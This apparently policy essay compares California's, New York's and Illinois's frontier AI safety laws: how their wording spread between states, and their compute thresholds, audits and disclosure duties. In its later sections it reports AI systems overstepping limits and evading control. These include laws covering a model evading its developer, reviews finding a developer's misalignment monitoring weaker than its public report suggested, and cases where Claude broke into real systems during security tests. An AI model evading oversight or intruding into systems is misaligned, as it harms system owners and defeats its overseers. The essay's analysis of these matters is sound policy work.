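The fiercest dispute was over "shrinkwrap" licences, whose terms a customer sees only after paying for the software and opening the box. The act generally made such terms binding if the customer went on to use the product. *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999) lists the opponents of an earlier draft, who included librarians, film and music companies, newspapers and the Federal Trade Commission. The Uniform Law Commission had worked on that draft with the American Law Institute, a private body of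 judges, lawyers and scholars. In April 1999 the two abandoned their plan to put it in the Uniform Commercial Code, and the Uniform Law Commission went ahead alone with a separate act.

Kobayashi and Ribstein thought the licence rules were probably efficient, but they doubted that states would adopt the act uniformly. Software companies also needed the act less after 1996, when a federal appeals court enforced a shrinkwrap licence against a man who had bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings on a commercial website.

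Federal law also encouraged states to adopt the Electronic Transactions Act. In 2000 Congress passed its own law on electronic signatures and let states displace the main rule by enacting the uniform text, so a state that wanted its own law to govern had a reason to choose that wording. The gap between 49 states and two reflects this encouragement as well as the content of the acts.

Still, frontier AI laws differ in content in a similar way. Almost nobody loses when an electronic signature becomes valid, but rules on software licences, like rules on who pays for harm from AI, move money and risk between organized groups. Publishing duties may therefore spread more easily than liability rules, even if the duties do not affect whether liability rules spread.

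### When uniformity helps

Uniform law saves money when people deal across state lines. A seller learns one rule instead of fifty, and judges can draw on decisions from other states. Each new adopter also makes the shared rule more useful to the rest, which economists call a network effect. Kobayashi and Ribstein add that uniform state laws can make Congress less likely to take over a subject. But states with identical rules cannot compare alternatives or compete to offer a better one. Kobayashi and Ribstein think these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits when transactions are changing quickly.

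Suppose each design for a law has a 30 percent chance of working well, independent of the others. Three states that share one design have a 30 percent chance of getting a good law. If they try three different designs, all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 66 percent. The other states benefit only if they can tell which design worked and then switch to it.

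In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) found that states tended to adopt the Commission's proposals when a cost-benefit analysis favoured uniformity. But the Commission also issued many acts on subjects where uniformity was inefficient, and its influence got some of them enacted. States can also reach similar laws without the Commission. In *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, Kobayashi and Ribstein (1995) found that state laws on limited liability companies had become significantly uniform where uniformity was worth having, and that herd behaviour did not explain the pattern.

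The case for uniform state laws on frontier AI is mixed. The few rich companies that build these models can afford to follow several sets of rules, so a single text saves them less than it would save millions of small firms. But they sell the same models nationwide, and conflicting rules on release would be expensive. The technology changes quickly, which favours letting states experiment, but disasters are rare, so states would have little evidence about which experiments worked. Common forms and deadlines for reporting are easier to justify than a common standard for how much safety is enough.

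### Revising shared text together

Copied laws can still change if their adopters can amend them together. The best example is the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers cheques, wire transfers, sales of goods and loans secured on business property. The Commission and the American Law Institute maintain it jointly, and every state has enacted all or most of it.

Article 9 of the Code covers secured loans. A bank that lends against a company's equipment files a public notice so that later lenders know about its claim. Under the old rules, the bank generally filed where the equipment was. The 1998 revision generally required it to file where the borrower was legally located, which for a corporation is the state of incorporation. If only half the states had switched, lenders would have had to search and file in two places. The drafters therefore wrote one start date, 1 July 2001, into the text.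 Every state enacted the revision, 46 of them kept to that date, and the other four followed within six months.

The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code have gone less smoothly. They add an Article 12 on "controllable electronic records", a category that includes many cryptocurrencies. More than half the states have enacted them, but South Dakota's governor vetoed them in 2023 because she thought their definition of money favoured a central bank digital currency. Alaska legislators were still considering them in April 2026, along with changes from 2018, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written hearing summary, *Committee hears SB 252 to update Alaska's UCC and add rules* (2026).

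Revision can fail, as it did with the sales article. The Commission and the Institute amended it in 2003, but no state enacted the amendments, and the two bodies withdrew them in 2011. Industry and consumer groups could not agree on a replacement, so much of the wording from the 1950s remains in force. It fits software badly, which was the reason for drafting a separate article on software.

The Code's owners can also repair it without going to legislatures. Official Comments explain each section, and a Permanent Editorial Board issues further commentary. Judges are not bound by the comments but often follow them. In February 2026 the Uniform Law Commission announced a fast-track joint committee on cheque and wire fraud, which will consider whether to amend the text, change the comments or issue new commentary.

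### What the frontier AI laws lack

No organization is responsible for the text that California, New York and Illinois share. Each legislature can amend only its own statute, and the three states' official reviews begin in different years. If California replaced the 10^26 threshold with a test of what a model can do, a developer might have duties in California but none in New York until New York's legislature passed its own amendment. A responsible organization could have proposed one change to all three states with one start date. Without one, a state that wants to correct the text must either persuade the others separately or accept that the laws will differ, and legislators may decide that a correction is not worth the trouble.

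The laws also lack official commentary. California's definition of catastrophic risk depends on a "material" risk, and New York requires safety frameworks "in detail", but no shared guide explains how much risk is material or how much detail is enough. Three Attorneys General could therefore read the same sentence in three ways. Uniform acts usually direct courts to consider the need for consistency between states, and the Iowa Legislature's *SF 2070* lists uniform interpretation by judges among the aims of the state's own commission.

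Shared ownership would also have drawbacks. Illinois added audits on its own, whereas a national committee might have spent years seeking consensus and left them out. Critics have long accused the drafters of the Commercial Code of favouring business. The Commission can also be slow. In 2026 it updated a 1983 act on transfers to minors that all 50 states had adopted. Shared ownership would probably make the frontier AI laws easier to keep current and consistent, but not necessarily stronger.

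### Who has started work on AI

The Uniform Law Commission has no project on frontier models. In September 2023 it formed a committee on state governments' use of AI, with a remit that includes procurement, audits and bias, according to the Consumer Data Industry Association. That committee was still at the study stage in 2026, and the Commission's *Study Committees* page lists no committee on frontier AI.

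Associations of legislators have chosen narrower subjects. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (2025) describes a draft from the National Council of Insurance Legislators that would require qualified people, not automated systems, to make every decision to deny an insurance claim. The Council of State Governments instead collects laws that states have already passed and offers them to other states.

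ALEC has moved faster, and mostly towards less regulation. According to the Cato Institute, ALEC's 2024 model act lets companies apply for temporary relief from state rules while they test AI products. In July 2025 its task forces approved a "Right to Compute" bill, which would let a state restrict the lawful use of computing resources only for a compelling reason and with narrowly tailored rules. Montana had passed a law of that name earlier in the year, so ALEC was again following a state.

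The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on risks from advanced AI, has also published a model bill on liability. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The bill offers 10^26 operations as one way to identify a developer, in brackets so that legislators can change the figure, but it defines the models themselves by their capabilities. Complying with a regulation would not by itself shield a company from liability. Legislators who want a liability law now have a draft to start from, although it has no network like ALEC's behind it.

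The American Law Institute is also working on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and the project's advisers met on 26 June 2026. The Institute's Principles usually make recommendations to courts and legislatures instead of offering a statute to enact. All three frontier AI laws leave existing remedies in place, so judges could draw on the Principles when victims sue, even if no legislature acts.

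## How California's text reached New York and Illinois

New York began with a stricter bill of its own and cut it back to California's text. Illinois legislators started from the California and New York laws, added audits, and passed the result in little more than two weeks.

### New York's own bill

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. The New York State Senate's first print of the bill included the ban on risky releases, required a yearly independent audit, and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Fines could reach 5 percent of the developer's total spending on computing to train its frontier models, or 15 percent for a repeat violation.

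Before the vote in June, legislators removed the audits and the whistleblower section. They also replaced the percentages with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, which helped the biggest companies most. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing would have faced a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation under the March version, but up to $10 million under the June one.

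Legislators also narrowed the definition of critical harm. Under the March text, harm inflicted by someone else counted if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. Under the June text, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

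The New York State Senate's June print kept the ban on risky releases. It also required developers to install appropriate safeguards and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers had to show the Attorney General their safety protocols on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

The bill's ban used the term "unreasonable risk" without defining it. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that this gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide what the term meant.

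### The bargain in Sacramento

While New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's decision, California legislators were rewriting SB 53. In July 2025 it was still much like the New York bill. The July analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a bill that, like New York's, covered harm to more than 100 people and required a "safety and security protocol", a term both bills took from SB 1047.

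By early September, legislators had amended the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped the audit requirement, raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally, and could send confidential summaries to the state instead. A false statement about risk no longer broke the law if the developer had made it reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

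By the time Hochul acted on the RAISE Act in December, she had a finished alternative in California's law, which that state's governor had signed and a leading developer had supported. She and legislative leaders agreed on a rewrite, which New York calls a chapter amendment. The New York State Legislature's text of the amendment drops the release ban, the duties to install safeguards and keep repeatable test records, and the Attorney General's right to see the nearly complete protocol.

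New York also adopted several of the concessions that California legislators had made to their opponents, including the $500 million test, the good-faith exception and the confidential summaries.

The definition of a reportable incident shows the possible harm of copying California's text. Under New York's June bill, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. California's July draft covered any unauthorized access to the weights. The September version covered unauthorized access only if it led to death or bodily injury, and New York and Illinois both adopted that version. A company whose model is stolen may therefore not have to report the theft under any of the three laws until somebody is hurt.

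New York kept a clause that lets developers argue someone else was responsible for a harm. It also made large developers pay for the new oversight office in proportionate shares.

### One definition compared

All three statutes define "catastrophic risk" in almost identical words. This wording replaced New York's own definition of critical harm, as this comparison of the June bill with the final statutes shows.

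| Part of the definition | New York's bill, June 2025 | All three statutes | Change for New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | Stricter |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | Kept in substance |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A model giving expert-level help to create or release one | Reworded around the model's help |
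| Conduct without meaningful human control | Any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | Cut to a short list, with cyberattacks added |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | A model evading its developer or user | Added |
| Publicly available information | No exception | Excluded | Exception added |

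The exchange therefore halved New York's casualty threshold and extended the law to models that escape control. But the definition now restricts companies less. In June it determined which models a company could not release, while in the final act it mainly determines what a company must write about and report.

All three statutes list "theft, including theft by false pretense", a phrase that shows the text came from California. New York's penal law calls that crime larceny, and the June bill had referred to the penal law instead.

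### Sixteen days in Illinois

Illinois had its own frontier safety proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (H.B. 3506). In spring 2026, however, the largest developers were promoting two other Illinois bills, which treated liability in opposite ways.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability when their models helped cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A WIRED report quoted in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*, called this a shift in strategy because OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that might make developers liable. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which, according to Fortune (2026), would have required developers to publish safety plans and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

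OpenAI changed its position within weeks. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in May that the company did not support the liability shield. She said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it helped bring states into line with emerging national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026).

Illinois lawmakers put new contents into an existing bill, SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a bill tracker's record, shows that the bill had been in the Senate since January 2025 under the placeholder title "BUSINESS-TECH". Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the amended bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, sixteen days after the first amendment was filed.

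Legislators were open about the borrowing. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, said it was nearly the same as the New York and California measures, according to The Center Square. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported that legislators wanted a "de facto" national standard and that industry lobbyists had urged them to seek one.

Illinois's drafters followed California on whistleblowers and on the wording of the framework duty. They took the 72-hour deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the ownership statement from New York. The final act leaves out two proposals from the same session, the liability shield in SB 3444 and the liability for harm to children in SB 3261. Legislators also added an amendment making clear that private citizens could not sue under the act.

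### Following the audit clause

The audit requirement is the best test of whether a provision missing from California's law can come back later. It appeared in several bills before any state enacted it.

| Text | Audit requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Yearly from 2026 | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | Yearly from the act's start | Removed before the June vote |
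| SB 53, July 2025 | Yearly from 2030 | Removed by September |
| RAISE Act as rewritten, 2026 | None | Enacted |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | None; developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | Pending in June 2026 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Required | Pending in June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly from 2028 | Enacted |

In California, a committee added the audits to follow the advice of Newsom's expert group. It set them to start in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, stressed that developers would write their own safety protocols and then have to follow them. The audits were a way to check that they did, but the requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months.

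The bill that both houses of New York's legislature approved in June 2025 has no audit clause. Legislators had already dropped the requirement, so neither Hochul nor California's final text can have caused its removal. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* says instead that the state initially passed an audit requirement and then dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

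New York's discarded draft seems to have been the main source for Illinois. Both texts require a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". In both, the duty starts on the general start date or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results.

One passage in Illinois's version looks like a leftover from New York's draft. The auditor must assess how the developer has chosen and empowered senior staff responsible for "such implementation", but nothing earlier in the clause explains which implementation this is. The matching passage in New York's draft referred to senior staff responsible for compliance, whom the developer had to name in its safety protocol. Illinois's list of framework topics doesn't require developers to name these staff.

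A clause that fails in one state can survive as a draft and become law in another. Copying kept that possibility open in Illinois, because advocates had wording ready when legislators were willing to use it.

The clause was easier to pass in Illinois because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and because legislators amended it and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that the amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI. They clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit must cover and how companies could protect confidential information. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the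 delay leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise auditors will need.

Illinois also protected its audit requirement against a weaker federal standard. In New York, a company that follows an approved federal rule counts as complying with the state's incident-reporting duty. In Illinois, following such a rule counts as complying with the whole act, but only if the rule requires audits at least as strict as the state's.

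The audit clause supports the stepping-stone view, but Illinois strengthened the shared text with the consent of two of the companies it regulates. A liability or licensing bill that every leading developer opposed would be much harder to pass.

### Counting copied sentences

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) used software to search for copies of three model bills on AI.

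The researchers collected state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 that contained terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "facial recognition". They discarded bills that mentioned the terms only in passing, along with budget bills and bills from Puerto Rico's legislature, which are mostly in Spanish. That left 1,804 bills, 240 of them federal. In bills longer than 5,000 words, they kept only the passages around the AI terms.

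Next, the software split each text into sentences and ignored any with fewer than ten words. It compared each remaining sentence of a model bill with the text of every collected bill, using a score based on how many characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one passage into the other.

The framework duty gives a simple example of such a score. California and Illinois require a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches all of the following". New York's version "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles all of the following". Changing the first phrase into the second takes 21 insertions and deletions, ten to add "in detail" with its space and eleven to turn "approaches" into "handles". The phrases total 155 characters, including spaces, so their similarity is 1 − 21/155, or 86 percent. Pham and colleagues used a more flexible version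 of this score that looks for the best match within a longer text.

They called a bill highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more. The results were:

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday, a maker of human resources software | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council | 0 | 2 | 2 |

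At most 25 bills, or about 1.4 percent of the total, matched a model bill. The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have helped reduce the number of Workday copies. The choice of threshold also affects which bills count as copies. An earlier journalistic investigation had listed a Connecticut bill as similar to Workday's, but it fell short of the ten-sentence test, while an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had not listed passed.

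These counts show how unusual the frontier laws are, but they cannot show how the frontier AI template spread. The data end in April 2025, five months before California's final text existed, and the researchers compared bills with three model bills, not with one another.

Later work has found similar patterns. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions, while repetition within a state was common. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a text-similarity study from Georgia Tech, found that legislators often reintroduced their own state's bills and seldom reused another state's text from an earlier session.

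New York and Illinois copied far more from California than is usual. Besides definitions, which other states also share, they copied the ten framework topics, the contents of the transparency report and the rules on misleading statements.

### Copying or common causes

The similarities among the frontier laws have several possible causes. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six state bills with European rules, company commitments and Anthropic's policy proposal. It attributes most of the agreement among them to "coevolution", in which many of the same companies, academics and advocates took part in each process. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote California's expert report and was a vice-chair for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

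Comparing New York's successive drafts helps separate some of these influences. The March 2025 bill already had the threshold of 10^26 operations, a published safety protocol and 72-hour incident reports, so these cannot have come from California's September text. CSIS traces the threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Other features entered New York's text only in the rewrite, including the $500 million revenue test, the 50-casualty threshold and the exact contents of the transparency report. That report must give, in the same order as California's, the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The simplest explanation is that New York's drafters worked from California's statute.

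The other possible sources explain the general approach better than the details.

California's expert report stressed transparency, but it also supported outside assessments and whistleblower protection. New York's final act requires neither, so the report cannot have been its main guide.

The companies' own safety frameworks probably mattered more. The New York State Legislature found that major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry best practice, and that the law was needed because some disclosures were inconsistent or insufficient. The leading companies could therefore easily accept a duty to publish in any state.

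Anthropic wrote its Frontier Model Transparency Framework for legislators, and CSIS chose it for comparison because it appeared during the main debates over the state bills. The framework proposed disclosure duties for only the largest developers, much as the states did. It may have influenced the laws' design, but CSIS found no security measures in it, while all three laws require developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights.

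In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies promised not to deploy models whose risks they judged unacceptable. If those commitments had been the model for state law, a release ban would have been an obvious provision. New York had one and removed it, which left its law weaker on this point than a promise some of the companies had already made.

The defeat of SB 1047 is the hardest cause to separate from copying. It showed everyone involved that a governor might veto a strict bill. Yet New York's legislature passed a release ban nine months after Newsom's veto, so the veto had not deterred legislators there. Hochul might have rejected the ban even if California had never passed SB 53. But California's law gave her a specific replacement, with the revenue test and exceptions already negotiated.

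Copying is easier to establish for Illinois, because legislators and companies said they aimed to match the other states. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the three laws form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states build a national standard by passing matching laws. The companies wanted uniformity for its own sake, which is a reason to copy the text whether or not it works.

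Copying therefore explains the shared wording, and probably why New York and Illinois accepted particular exceptions and limits. It explains much less about why they chose to rely on disclosure, which the companies' practices and the veto of SB 1047 had already made attractive. By copying, New York gave up its June bill's limit on which models companies could release, enforced with fines of up to $30 million. It did not give up a private right to compensation, because the June bill did not let victims sue either.

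### Bills in other states

Few states have tried to write frontier safety laws. MultiState counts only a handful of such bills in each session, among thousands of AI bills. The two other state bills that CSIS examined took different approaches.

Massachusetts S. 2630 closely follows California's final text. It uses the same revenue test, casualty threshold and 15-day reporting period, and it also covers loss of control. Legislators had not approved it by June 2026.

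Michigan H.B. 4668 resembles the older generation of bills. It applies to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing to develop a model and more than $100 million on their models over the previous 12 months, so it could cover cheaper models that California's threshold misses. It requires outside audits and could penalize auditors who break the rules, but it lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS said in June 2026 that the bill was not close to final approval and might lose its audit requirement, as SB 53 did.

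CSIS suggests that California's final text may have had a "lock-in effect", since New York's and Massachusetts's bills quickly moved towards it. This is lock-in only in the loose sense. The closest example of lock-in in the strong sense is the loss of New York's release ban, though Hochul's own objections could also explain it. Illinois's approach to audits is evidence against lock-in.

States also have designs to draw on besides the template. Virginia and Connecticut recently enacted laws that rely on independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that check AI systems. In California, a later bill would create a state commission on AI standards and safety and define who counts as an AI auditor, according to the California State Assembly. The template has also reached Congress, where Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that combines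 the states' disclosure duties with the verification model.

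## Weaknesses the three laws share

Copying can lock in a flaw only if the original has one, and people disagree about whether California's text does. Its defenders point out that nobody yet knows which safety rules work for frontier models. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early they may entrench ineffective policies, and if they wait they may leave society exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state can draw on that evidence when it writes later rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly favours rules that respond to demonstrated risks over rules aimed at hypothetical ones, because the field has no agreed standards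 for dangerous behaviour.

A disclosure law that prevents little harm by itself may still be worth having if it produces good evidence. It won't produce that evidence if it misses the models and incidents that matter, so critics can judge the three laws by the evidence they produce.

### The compute threshold

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute as a stand-in for capability. Compute is convenient because a company can work out the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test.

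Training compute has quickly become a weaker stand-in for capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. That count includes the later stages of training, as the laws' definition does. Many used "considerably less", according to a quotation from the post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

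A Claude model below the compute threshold is not a "frontier model" under any of the three laws. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases one, its safety framework doesn't have to cover it, and an accident involving it is not a reportable incident. Anthropic probably remains covered as a company. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. But a developer that never crossed the threshold would have no obligations under these laws, however capable its models were.

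Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide an estimate of how quickly the threshold becomes outdated. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. By assuming that each score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty, they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, a result that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

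Reason Foundation used a much slower estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months. The two rates give these figures for the operations needed to get the same result:

| Years later | Sixfold gain each year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, a result that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 in December 2026. The estimate treats capability as a single number, so the compute needed for any particular dangerous skill could be falling faster or slower than that. The rate may also have risen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how badly 13 of OpenAI's models predicted unseen text and found that this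 error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The data come from one company, and bigger training runs could account for part of the change.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). He said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. If the sixfold estimate is right, a threshold of 10^25 would roughly restore the reach the law had when Newsom signed it. McCandlish also thought regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

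No agency in any of the three states can change the compute threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature in its yearly reviews. The statute directs the department to consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could check the answer. A compute threshold is simple and lets companies know in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to check because companies usually keep their compute figures secret from competitors. Before Kaplan's post, outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute.

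Legislators then have to pass a bill, and one that passed in autumn 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. At the sixfold rate, the result that once took 10^26 operations would by then take about 1.8 × 10^24, so a new threshold of 10^25 operations would be more than five times too high when it took effect. New York and Illinois would have to act separately.

SB 1047 would have partly addressed the problem of outdated thresholds by having its Board of Frontier Models approve new ones every year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that any federal law would need to give an agency similar power, because Congress can take years to pass even a change its members agree on. ARI is less worried about California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. Reason Foundation doubts that the department can be sure of persuading legislators even there.

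### Standards that developers write for themselves

All three laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none sets a minimum level of safety. As ARI points out, a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. It could later drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. If it found a serious catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 would not require it to address that risk beyond what its framework promised.

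This design may also discourage ambitious promises. A developer can be fined for breaking a commitment but not for leaving it out, so a detailed framework carries more legal risk than a vague one. New York's requirement that frameworks describe practices "in detail" counteracts this incentive. Ziosi et al. list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

The developer also judges whether its models have reached the danger levels it set. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Under a licensing law, an official would have to settle that disagreement. Under the three state laws, the company's judgment stands unless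 an Attorney General can show that it broke its framework or made a misleading statement.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 on ten principles, where 0 means "absent". Two principles scored 0, five scored 1, three scored 2, and none reached the top level. The analysis concludes that the law requires only "disclosure of intentions". The test is demanding, and it covers some matters that SB 53 was never meant to address, such as rights over training data. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have scored higher on the same test for safety, accountability and governance because it included a release ban, audits and a dedicated board.

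The three laws are easiest to defend on their lack of fixed safety standards. The compute threshold is their most precise technical rule, and it went out of date within about a year. A statutory list of required safeguards written in 2025 might have aged as badly, and changing it would also have required slow legislation. A duty to publish and follow a framework lets practice change without a new law. The American Enterprise Institute report adds that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. That matters most for companies that disclosed little before. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) contrasts Anthropic, which already published detailed safety documents, with xAI, which had been criticised for opaque testing.

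A legislature can set a general standard without listing safeguards. New York's June 2025 bill required appropriate safeguards and banned releases that created an unreasonable risk, and neither rule depended on a particular technique. The fast pace of AI is a good argument against detailed technical mandates but a weaker one against a duty of reasonable care, which courts have long applied to changing technologies.

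### Checking what developers publish

California and New York rely on developers to describe their own conduct accurately. ARI expects enforcement in California to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and to catch only fairly egregious cases. Tips may also be scarcer than the law's supporters had hoped, because late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify for whistleblower protection (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Newsom's own expert group had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing tobacco companies that distorted the public's understanding of the evidence.

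Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show most clearly what readers of such documents can miss. Anthropic invited these reviews, and none of the three laws required them.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Part of the case rested on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

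The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report, which is all that a transparency law provides, would therefore have been too reassured.

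Even these reviewers worked within limits. For the October review they had only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, although it removed nothing. Anthropic gave METR much more access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from learning how to move faster. That concern is real, and a law requiring full publication would make it worse. Giving an auditor or agency a legal right to see confidential evidence would avoid the problem.

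Developers can also make honest mistakes about their own systems. Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in one of its safety filters that the company had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar failure. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real systems, and found three. It found a fourth, from January, partly because staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization, in August and noticed some that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

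Illinois's yearly audits will address some of this from 2028. But METR's most serious criticisms were about whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions. An Illinois auditor does not have to judge that, so a company could pass the audit with a weak argument for the safety of its models.

Anthropic plans to go further voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says it will give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and that they will verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and its competitors don't have to adopt it. Ziosi et al. defend SB 53 because it empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but they also say California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

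### Which incidents count

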